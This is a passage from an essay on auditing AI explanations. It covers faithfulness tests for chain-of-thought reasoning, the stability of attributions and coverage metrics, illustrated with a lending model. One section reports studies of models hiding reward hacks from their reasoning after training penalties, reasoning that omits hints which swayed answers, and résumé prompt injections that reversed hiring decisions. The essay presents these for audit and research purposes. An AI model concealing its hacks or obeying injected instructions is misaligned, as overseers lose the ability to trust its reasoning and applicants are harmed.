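Barez and colleagues count reasoning as faithful only if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, and no critical factor is missing. They also list soundness, meaning that the reasoning is valid, but concede that a model can reason badly. An auditor should leave soundness out of the definition, because an audit needs a true account of the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is bad. The reasoning also needs testing when the answers are correct, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026)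 found no consistent relation between how unfaithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was right.

### Changing the input and reading the text

The most direct test of fidelity is to change one factor in the input and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, and the model's written reasons don't mention that factor, the reasons have left out something that affected the answer.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this test in 2023. They reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks when the bias pointed to wrong answers. The models wrote detailed arguments for those answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

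The test works only for factors the auditor thinks to change. A factor can also matter even if changing it leaves the answer the same. For the lending applicant with all four adverse factors, removing any one still results in a denial, so an auditor who looked only at the decision would conclude that none of them mattered.

In most later studies, experimenters plant a hint in the prompt so that they know what the model's text should mention. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

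Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models with downloadable weights. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted one, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

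The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind only reordered the options, and it switched so few answers that Young left it out of the comparison. The other five were pieces of text, and they switched the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

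DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the grading was looser. The effect of grading is visible in Young's own data, since the same texts were graded with two methods. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. The other method searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

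| Hint | Cases | Judge: reasoning depends on the hint | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
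| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the phrase search and the judge is widest for the professor. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view and then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the phrase search but could fail with the judge. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the twelve with the judge and first with the phrase search. An auditor usually wants to know whether a factor changed the decision, so a passing mention shouldn't be enough.

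A low rate of acknowledgment is evidence that the reasoning leaves things out, although Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Some answers may also switch to the hinted option by chance. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate doesn't show that the other steps mattered, or that the text includes every important factor the experimenter didn't plant.

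Real influences on a model's answer are also rarely as obvious as a labelled answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about a preference. The cues were either explicit or implicit, and appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned. Every model followed cues without mentioning them more often when they came through a tool than when they came from the user. In 28 of 30 comparisons, this also happened more often with implicit cues than with explicit ones. Tests with obvious hints therefore probably make written reasoning look more complete than it is in ordinary use.

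Which text the auditor reads also matters. Young ran a rougher keyword search separately on the reasoning and on the final answer shown to the user. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most things. Either way, an auditor who receives only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgments.

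### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

To test whether a model used the reasoning it wrote, researchers edit the reasoning, let the model continue from the edited version, and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. They found that the answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

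*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that these edits test different things. Cutting steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. The results can differ, since a model might follow a planted mistake to a wrong answer even though it would have answered correctly with no reasoning.

If a model gives the same answer after researchers delete a step from its written reasoning, that result alone doesn't show whether the model was using the step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. Researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still answers 12. The step may have had no effect on the answer, or it may have described a route the model was using, because models often have several routes to the same answer and can use another when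 one is blocked.

If editing a step changes the answer, the step may have mattered, or the edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves unpredictably. Black patches on textured images cause the same problem, and Barez and colleagues say nobody has solved it for written reasoning.

Sometimes a reader can see that the written reasoning is unfaithful without editing it. A model may calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 when it should be 13, and then use 13 a few lines later without comment. The final answer is right, but someone who followed the written steps would not have reached it.

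Barez and colleagues expect a model's written reasoning to be more faithful on hard problems, where the model can't reach the answer without working through it. On easy problems, the model may not need the reasoning it writes. Many audits involve easy decisions, such as whether a résumé meets three requirements or whether an applicant has two of three penalties, so the reasoning they examine may be less faithful.

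### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that is true of a model should help a reader predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test, which has two phases. A reader, who may be a person or another model, first sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered version. The reader then predicts again after seeing the explanation. The explanation's score is how much the second prediction improves on the first.

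The lending model refuses every applicant who has both a delinquency and many inquiries, so a reader who learns that these were the reasons for one refusal can correctly predict a refusal for everyone else with both. If the stated reason was instead high utilisation, the reader might predict a refusal for someone whose only adverse factor is high utilisation, but that person scores −5 and gets the loan.

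Experimenters need to tell readers explicitly to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used 50 questions with seven altered versions of each, and told participants to predict what "the robot" would answer regardless of their own beliefs. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warned the models acting as readers that the model they were predicting makes mistakes even on simple questions.

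*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the test to explanations that models gave after unusual behaviour or mistakes. Five models of very different ability served as readers. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not improve the readers' predictions. After the Qwen models were trained to give better explanations, the weaker readers predicted better and the stronger ones predicted worse. The trained models made confident, specific statements about what would have changed their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

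A prediction score therefore depends on the explanation, the reader, and the experimenter's choice of altered questions. Like AXE, which scores attributions on real cases only, it can't separate a cause from something merely correlated with it.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training may not fix these problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvements on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another, and training can also make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended.

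Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not feed into any product. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so the model appeared to be improving. But features typical of hacks became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

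The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning remained of some use. But the trend was misleading, because an auditor who counted openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Before using such counts, an auditor should ask whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

### Reasons checked against résumés

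Auditors can also compare a model's reasons with the record they are supposed to describe. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) does this for four language models that screen job applicants. Roy and colleagues planted or removed evidence of particular qualifications in artificial résumés, so they knew what each applicant could show. In some runs, a user without the authority to do so told the model to change its decision, or the résumé contained such an instruction. Roy and colleagues then checked whether the model's assessment and reasons still agreed with the résumé and with the rules on who may grant exceptions.

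The comparison covered 2,191 pairs of ordinary and manipulated runs in which the ordinary decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 decisions, and the justification had a new problem in all 93 cases. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" for the same résumé. Of the 2,098 pairs where the decision stayed the same, 8 had a new problem in the justification.

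The perfect score for reversed decisions is not very surprising, because if an applicant lacks a mandatory qualification and nobody with authority has waived it, no honest reason for shortlisting them fits both the résumé and the rules. The eight other cases are more useful to an auditor, because a check of the decisions alone would have missed them. The figure of eight in 2,098 counts only new problems and leaves out mistakes already present in the ordinary run, so it is not the overall error rate of the reasons. There may have been many such mistakes. In a separate test, the models had to say which qualifications a résumé supported, and their success at noticing removed requirements ranged from 26% to 87%.

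Roy and colleagues call this property fidelity, but they say it means observable consistency and does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored a résumé that lacked two required qualifications 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. A reason that cited the missing qualifications would be consistent with both versions of the résumé but would not explain the 23-point difference. The difference may be chance, since Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the caste groups to which they had assigned the surnames. They had to vary the names and compare scores to find this out, because the reasons alone could not have shown it.

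### When imperfect reasoning is good evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are still worth reading but aren't enough without further checks. They consider reasoning that rationalises a hint actively misleading, whereas reasoning that leaves out a shortcut can be incomplete without being false.

*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, makes a stronger case for using the written reasoning. It tests whether the reasoning helps to catch misbehaviour, even though it may not be fully faithful. GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, monitored one of OpenAI's advanced reasoning models for reward hacking in programming tasks during training. It did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

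That argument is convincing for audit questions about whether something has happened. If a hiring model writes in its reasoning that an applicant is too old, the auditor has a serious lead and can confirm it by changing the age and running the case again. Reading the reasoning is also an easy way to find factors worth testing and to reconstruct what led up to a particular incident. To check whether the stated reasons match an applicant's file, the auditor needs only the text and the file.

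A factor's absence from the written reasons is much weaker evidence than its presence. In the tests with preference cues, a monitor that read the transcripts did worse in the conditions where more cues went unmentioned. Finding no mention of age in ten thousand chains of thought doesn't establish that age has no effect on a hiring model's decisions. To establish that, an auditor has to vary the applicants' ages and check whether the decisions change.

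## Stability: whether similar cases get similar explanations

Stability is the degree to which similar cases, or repeated runs on one case, receive similar explanations. When stability is low, even a faithful explanation of one decision is of limited use in an audit. Stumpf and colleagues point out that measuring stability requires one metric for how similar two cases are and another for how similar two explanations are. They class stability as partly subjective because people may have to set or check both metrics.

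Take two applicants in the lending model. Ana has all four adverse factors, and Ben differs from her only in having a long credit history. The lender denies both, with scores of 4.5 and 0.5. These are their Shapley values, compared with a profile that has no adverse factors:

| | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

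The straight-line distance between the two rows is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, which is nearly as large as the biggest single value, so the explanations are unstable by this measure. But if the auditor compares only the top two reasons, the explanations appear stable because both applicants get the delinquency and the inquiries.

The right choice depends on the audit question. The top two reasons are enough to check whether similar applicants receive consistent notices. Checking how the lender uses utilisation requires more detail, because the top two reasons don't show that correcting it would take 4 points off Ana's score and nothing off Ben's.

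The measure of distance between cases needs as much care. Suppose the lender calls a history short if it is under 24 months, and Ana has 23 months while Ben has 25. The attributions change by 1.4 per unit of distance if history is measured in months, but by about 17 if it is measured in years. Rescaling the data removes the problem of units, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. An auditor looking for discrimination would treat two applicants who differ only in sex as alike, even if they are far apart in the data.

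### Three sources of change

An explanation can change because the case changed slightly, the method drew new random numbers, or someone retrained the model. These causes have different implications for an audit.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The case, slightly | Model and explanation method | The model treats the cases differently, or the method is erratic |
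| The method's random numbers | Case and model | The method is noisy |
| The model, retrained to similar accuracy | Case and explanation method | The new model works differently, or the method is noisy |

A single stability score would mix the effects of input noise with those of changes in the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for input noise, changes in the model, redundant features and drift over time. Each score is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the average change in the explanation, so a score of 1 means the explanation did not change. On one image classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.99 for both input noise and changes between training checkpoints, but 0.81 for redundant features.

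### A slightly different case

The standard formula comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*:

instability at x = largest value, over nearby cases x′, of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for case x, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. The formula finds the neighbour for which the explanation changes most relative to the change in the case. In one of their examples, a network recognised a bull mastiff with a confidence of 0.7308. After a barely visible change to the image, the confidence was 0.7307, but the heatmap looked very different.

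Finding the worst neighbour requires a search, and a short search can miss it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per case for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Even with this shorter search, LIME and SHAP appeared more prone to instability than methods that use the model's gradients. An auditor who receives a low instability value should ask how thoroughly the company searched.

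For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also give a version that looks only at real cases in the dataset. Ana has four neighbours who differ from her in one fact, and the attributions change by 2.8, 2.8, 3 and 2.5. Her instability is the largest of these, 3, which comes from the neighbour without a delinquency. But 3 is also the model's penalty for a delinquency, so a correct explanation of a lender's model with harsher penalties would get a worse score. They say no single value is ideal, and use the formula only to compare methods.

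Some explanations change abruptly between similar cases because of what they measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this for ReLU networks, a common type whose output is piecewise linear. The inputs fall into regions, and the score is linear within each one. Gradient-based attributions give the slope of the score, which is constant within a region but changes abruptly at the boundary, even though the score itself hardly changes. Both explanations can be true because the slope really is different on each side.

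Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the 2018 formula assumes the model behaves alike on similar inputs. They argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does, and propose dividing by the change in the model's output or in its internal representation instead. In its simplest form, the output version is:

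output-relative instability = ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / |s(x) − s(x′)|

Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes in the attributions to compare methods with different scales, and set a minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. They tested seven ways of producing attributions, one of them random, on three datasets, with 50 altered versions of each of 100 cases. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, did best on the new measures.

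For Ana and Ben, the attributions change by 2.8 while the score changes by 4, a ratio of only 0.7. This is a fairer measure of the explanation, but the formula fails on another pair. Cara has a short history, high utilisation and many inquiries, and scores 1.5. Dev has a delinquency instead of the inquiries, and scores 2. Their attributions are (2, 2, 0, 2.5) and (2, 2, 3, 0), which are 3.9 apart, while their scores differ by 0.5. The ratio is 7.8 even though both explanations are exactly right, because people can get similar scores for different reasons. Comparing internal representations is meant to address this, but it requires access to the model's internals and a third distance measure for them.

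Researchers disagree on whether a high ratio is bad. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) use almost the same ratio for two measures. They call it sensitivity for small changes to a case, and want it low. They call it contrastivity for changes that reverse the decision, and want it high because the explanation should reflect the reversal. When they compared eight versions of Shapley values, those with high contrastivity also tended to be more sensitive to small changes. Both measures apply to an applicant just above the lender's threshold, because some small changes to the application would reverse the decision and others would not.

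### The same case, run again

Many explanation methods rely on random sampling. LIME draws random variants of the case, and common implementations of SHAP sample combinations of features when there are too many to try them all. If two runs differ only in their random numbers, any difference between the explanations comes from the sampling rather than the model.

*To trust or not to trust an explanation*, a 2021 paper, introduced a measure of this as part of a toolkit called LEAF. It takes the most important features from each run and averages the overlap over all pairs of runs:

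overlap of A and B = features in both lists / features in either list

If two lists of four features share three, they contain five different features in total, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The experiment ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 100 cases, for six kinds of classifier and four datasets. LIME often named different features from one run to the next. SHAP was perfectly stable on the dataset with 10 features but not on those with 15, 30 and 279. The software tried every combination of features when there were 11 or fewer and sampled combinations when there were more. The paper concluded that SHAP was not more stable than LIME in general. The lending model has four features and therefore only sixteen combinations, so its Shapley values are the same every time.

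More recent results favour SHAP. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called DiCE 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. They tested how far down the feature ranking the order can be trusted. They plotted the spread of each feature's attributions over the 50 runs and counted two features as separated if their spreads barely overlapped. The score, k, is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another.

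For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every case in two datasets, and on 74% and 96% of cases in the other two. On the first two datasets, SHAP gave practically identical attributions in every run, which Conti and colleagues explain by the large number of samples. Repeatability can therefore depend on how much computing the company uses as well as on the method.

The score can overstate stability when features tie. Ana's history and utilisation both have a true value of 2, so a slightly noisy method would rank either feature third, more or less at random. But k would still be 3, because whichever feature comes third is well separated from the two above it, and the definition includes no comparison with the fourth. An auditor should rely only on Ana's top two features.

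### A retrained model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and the explanations may change even if accuracy does not. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models predicted default almost equally well. Lin and Wang ranked the features by importance in each model and found that some kept a consistent rank, and that a feature's consistency was related to its importance. An auditor who cites a particular feature should therefore check whether its rank stays consistent after retraining.

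The choice of measure can also reverse which model's explanations look most stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by surface, and explained twenty retrained versions of each. When they correlated the full rankings of 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, at 0.92, while the two tree-based models scored 0.76 to 0.79. When they compared only the top five features, the tree-based models were the most stable, with average overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80. Their correlations on the full rankings were lower because many of the features hardly matter, and the order of those features is mostly noise.

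These figures don't isolate the effect of retraining, because each version also had a new split of the data and therefore new cases to explain. Different kinds of model all had average accuracies between 83% and 87%, but their top-five lists had an average overlap of only 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five. Balfaqih and Arief then neutralised the top five features in each model and found that predictions moved about four times as much as when they neutralised random features. They take this as evidence that the models really rely on different features. The result is good evidence that the listed features matter, but not that the lists are complete.

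Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable, and they checked the proof by computer. It concerns rankings of features by importance, and three properties one might want:

- faithful: the ranking agrees with the importance of each feature in the model
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce
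- complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other

No ranking can have all three properties if equally good models can differ in which of two features matters more, as happens when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose that, in the lender's data, a short history and high utilisation always occur together. A model that assigns 4 points to the history alone then gives every real applicant the same score as a model that assigns 4 points to utilisation alone. Ana's attributions are (4, 0, 3, 2.5) in the first model and (0, 4, 3, 2.5) in the second. A single ranking for both models must put one of these two features above the other, so it will be wrong for one of the models.

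Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. For Ana, averaging the two models' attributions gives (2, 2, 3, 2.5), with a tie between the first two features. But the average doesn't describe either model, and the lender used only one of them to refuse her.

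Caraker and colleagues also conclude that audits which use SHAP to look for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated. That goes too far for an audit of one deployed model. In the proof, a ranking is unstable if it differs between models, but accurate explanations of two different models should differ. They also distinguish between explaining a particular model and explaining what models of that kind tend to learn. The result is still worrying for applicants, because the reason on Ana's notice may depend on a random seed. That problem comes from how the lender chose its model, and a more stable explanation would only hide it.

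### Guarantees

A proof of stability can cover every case within a stated range, whereas measurements cover only the neighbours and runs tested. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input cannot exceed G / (2σ). Here G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the noise that the method averages over, so doubling σ halves the limit.

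Averaging over a wider area makes an explanation more stable but less specific to the case. If a method averaged Ana's attributions with Ben's, both would get (1, 1, 3, 2.5), which would be perfectly stable but wrong for both of them.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses smoothing, to produce heatmaps that provably stay the same under any change to the image within a certain distance. Sengupta and colleagues also prove a lower limit for their noise score, but they assume that the explanation changes smoothly with its input, which is much of what an auditor wants to find out.

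Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid both smoothing and that assumption, but they define stability differently. They treat an explanation as a set of features and call it stable if the model's prediction from those features alone stays the same when a few more are added. In one example, the parts of a photo that LIME selected were enough for a network to classify it as a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more parts changed the prediction to coral reef. Earlier work required the prediction to stay the same for every addition of up to r features. Jin and colleagues instead estimate the share of additions that leave it unchanged, by sampling them at random. The estimate takes 738 samples to get within 5 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence, however many features there are.

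In Ana's case, this measure works much like the sufficiency test for fidelity. The lender denies everyone with a delinquency and many inquiries, so that pair scores 100%. The measure would not detect the difference between Ana and Ben. It can also give a high score to a bad explanation. Given only high utilisation, the model approves the loan, and it still approves after any one of the other three factors is added. Utilisation alone is therefore perfectly stable for single additions, although it leads to the opposite decision from the lender's. An auditor who receives such a certificate should first check that the named features reproduce the original outcome.

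### When stability conflicts with fidelity

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless. Sengupta and colleagues included a constant explanation in one comparison. It got the maximum score of 1 for stability over time, but a simple model built on the features it ranked highest predicted nothing. Gradient-based attributions scored only 0.21 for stability, yet the features they picked explained 87% of the variation. The method Sengupta and colleagues favour also has zero drift in their main tests, but they say this is true by construction, so its perfect scores are weak evidence in its favour.

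An auditor could rule out constant explanations by checking fidelity first and then preferring the most stable explanation that passes, but this doesn't remove the conflict between fidelity and stability. Shapley values have to add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, which is 9.5 for Ana and 5.5 for Ben. Two lists of four numbers whose totals differ by 4 must be at least 2 apart, and they get that close only if every number changes by 1. The most stable attribution that adds up correctly would therefore assign half of the difference between Ana and Ben to the delinquency and the inquiries, which they have in common. The Shapley values change by 2.8 because they assign the whole difference to history and utilisation, the two features on which Ana and Ben differ.

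The instability here comes from the model. An auditor can confirm this by lowering each applicant's utilisation and running the model again. Ana's score falls by 4 and Ben's doesn't change, so the model treats them differently and their explanations should differ. If both scores had fallen by the same amount, the auditor would have had reason to suspect the explanation method.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. Someone who wants to learn about the world, such as what causes defaults, may want an explanation that ignores the model's quirks, but someone debugging the model needs to see them. An auditor usually needs to see them too. If the lender's cut-off at 24 months makes utilisation count against Ana but not Ben, that may be the audit's most important finding, and a smoother explanation would hide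 it.

There are still good reasons to require some kinds of stability. Two auditors who examine the same decision with the same method should report the same reasons. If they don't, neither report is worth much, and a company could keep running the software until it produced a harmless reason. Stability also lets an auditor generalise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation has to stay roughly constant across similar cases before anyone can use it to predict how the model treats them. An auditor who assumed that Ana's explanation also applied to Ben would wrongly expect lower utilisation to help him. Coverage measures how far an explanation extends, and an explanation that changes with every small difference between applicants can't extend far.

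Repeated runs should therefore meet a strict standard, because the auditor learns nothing about the model from random variation. The reasons an auditor intends to cite should be the same in every run, and if they aren't, the auditor needs more samples or a different method. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. For neighbouring cases, no fixed limit on the difference between explanations makes sense, but a large difference is a reason to test the model on both cases. After retraining, the auditor has to repeat the work, since even a correct finding about the old model may not be true of the new one.

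## Coverage: how many cases the explanations account for

Even a faithful and stable explanation of Ana's refusal says little about applicants who are unlike her, and an auditor usually has to reach a verdict on the whole system. Coverage is the share of relevant cases that the explanations in hand account for. Researchers use "coverage" and "completeness" for three different quantities, so it helps to give each its own name:

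- *reach*: the share of cases to which one explanation applies
- *availability*: the share of cases for which a usable explanation exists
- *completeness*: the share of the factors at work in a case that its explanation names

The rule "the lender denies anyone with a delinquency and many inquiries" applies to 4 of the 16 profiles, so its reach is 25%. If the explanation software gives a usable result for 900 of 1,000 applicants, its availability is 90%. If Ana's notice lists only the delinquency and the inquiries as reasons, it names two of the four factors that count against her, so its completeness is 50%.

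Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, call an explanation complete if it covers every component the AI uses or if it generalises to many of the AI's outputs. Stumpf and colleagues in the Dagstuhl group started from that paper's list of criteria but split this one in two. They discuss whether an explanation names all critical factors under fidelity, and reserve coverage for the requirement that "the explanations should cover as many cases as possible". In their hiring example, this means getting local explanations for a sizeable number of applicants, because an explanation of one applicant's result may not hold for another. Coverage on the Dagstuhl list therefore combines how many cases each explanation applies to with how many cases have an explanation available.

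An auditor who makes claims about a whole system needs to know what share of cases the software can explain and how many cases each explanation applies to. Suppose none of the explanations of a hiring model mentions age. If the software could explain only 60% of the applicants, the finding doesn't cover the other 40%. And if each explanation applies to just one applicant, the auditor has learned only about the applicants in the sample and has to use statistics to draw conclusions about everyone else.

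Completeness matters for whether a single explanation is true, but it is easy to raise if nobody checks for false entries. The usual test of the reasons that language models write is to change the input, here by inserting a word, and read the explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) therefore adds a second count to this test. The true positive rate is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, and the false positive rate is the share of words without influence that they mention. An explanation that listed every word would score 100% on both.

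### Rules with a stated reach

It is hard to tell how far a list of attributions extends, but anyone can check whether a case meets the conditions of a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, defined coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and precision as how accurate those predictions are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, then defined both for the rule itself:

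precision = share of the cases meeting the rule that get the same output as the explained case

coverage = share of all cases that meet the rule

The Anchors method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, which was 95% in the paper's experiments. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every case, and adds one condition at a time. After each addition, it samples cases that meet the rule and estimates how often the output stays the same.

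The precision requirement alone would be useless, because a rule that repeats every detail of the case always passes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make the same point about local explanations in general. If an explanation applies to a single case, it can match the model perfectly and still tell nobody anything beyond the decision. They don't treat greater reach as always better, since a simple explanation that applied everywhere would have to replace the model. (Narrow explanations are also harder for an outsider to verify.)

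In the lending model, the trade between precision and coverage looks like this:

| Deny if the applicant has | Profiles covered (of 16) | Precision | Denials covered (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, high utilisation and a delinquency | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Delinquency and many inquiries | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Delinquency | 8 | 62.5% | 5 |

Dropping the inquiries from the second rule doubles its coverage, but the rule is then wrong for three of the eight profiles it applies to.

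Ribeiro and colleagues measured the trade on three datasets with three kinds of model. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. The average coverage of a single rule was much lower and varied a great deal:

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a loan will turn out bad | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
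| Whether a released prisoner will be re-arrested | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Coverage is lowest when a decision is close. One man in the income data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. The rule explaining his prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, sex, age band and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Auditors often most want to understand borderline cases, but rules explain them poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation such as LIME's may give more insight in these cases, but warn that people may apply it too widely.

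A study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course supports that warning. Participants saw explanations and then predicted the model's output on new cases, or answered "I don't know". On the income data, after one LIME explanation, they made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After one rule, they made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were always right. On the re-arrest data, however, about 98% of their predictions were right after one explanation of either kind, and this fell to 73% after a second LIME explanation.

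An explanation's average accuracy isn't enough to decide how widely to apply it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can match the model well on average across a neighbourhood and still be wrong for the cases there that meet the explanation's stated conditions. In the paper's experiments, when explanations were short enough to be practical, a small average error was usually a reliable sign that they were accurate for those cases too. An auditor can check this directly by sampling cases that meet the conditions.

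### The refusals that a perfect rule misses

The rule "deny if delinquency and many inquiries" misses two denials, those of Cara, who has many inquiries but no delinquency, and Dev, who has a delinquency but not many inquiries. Both have a short history and high utilisation. The rule covers one of the three denied profiles with that combination and all three of the other denied profiles.

Counting profiles also hides how common each one is. Suppose 20% of applicants have both a short history and high utilisation, 5% have a delinquency, 20% have many inquiries, and the three are independent of one another. Among 10,000 applicants, the rule then does much worse:

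| Applicants | Refusals | Covered by the rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history and high utilisation | 480 | 20 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| All | 560 | 100 | 18% |

The rule's coverage of refusals has dropped from 67% to 18%, although neither the rule nor the model has changed. If young people are more likely to have short credit histories, an auditor who relied on this rule would understand why older applicants were refused but know almost nothing about why younger ones were. An auditor should weight coverage by how common the cases are, and report it separately for each group that matters to the audit. Liao and colleagues also mention coverage across subgroups as a way to measure whether explanations generalise.

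Two more rules would cover the missing refusals: one for a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency, and another that replaces the delinquency with many inquiries. Choosing rules that complement one another can also greatly increase coverage on real data. For the boosted trees in the re-arrest data, the average rule covered 4.8% of cases, but ten rules that Ribeiro and colleagues selected for their combined coverage covered about half. The selection method repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered. This is efficient, but it leaves unusual people until last, and an auditor who stops at ten rules may never reach them.

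A rule with low coverage can still be worth investigating. One rule from the re-arrest data predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. This group is narrow, but the rule includes race, which is a good reason to change race alone and run the model again.

### How many cases to explain

If the explanations are local and have little reach, an auditor has to explain a sample of cases and generalise from it. When a pattern occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases include it at least once is:

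1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

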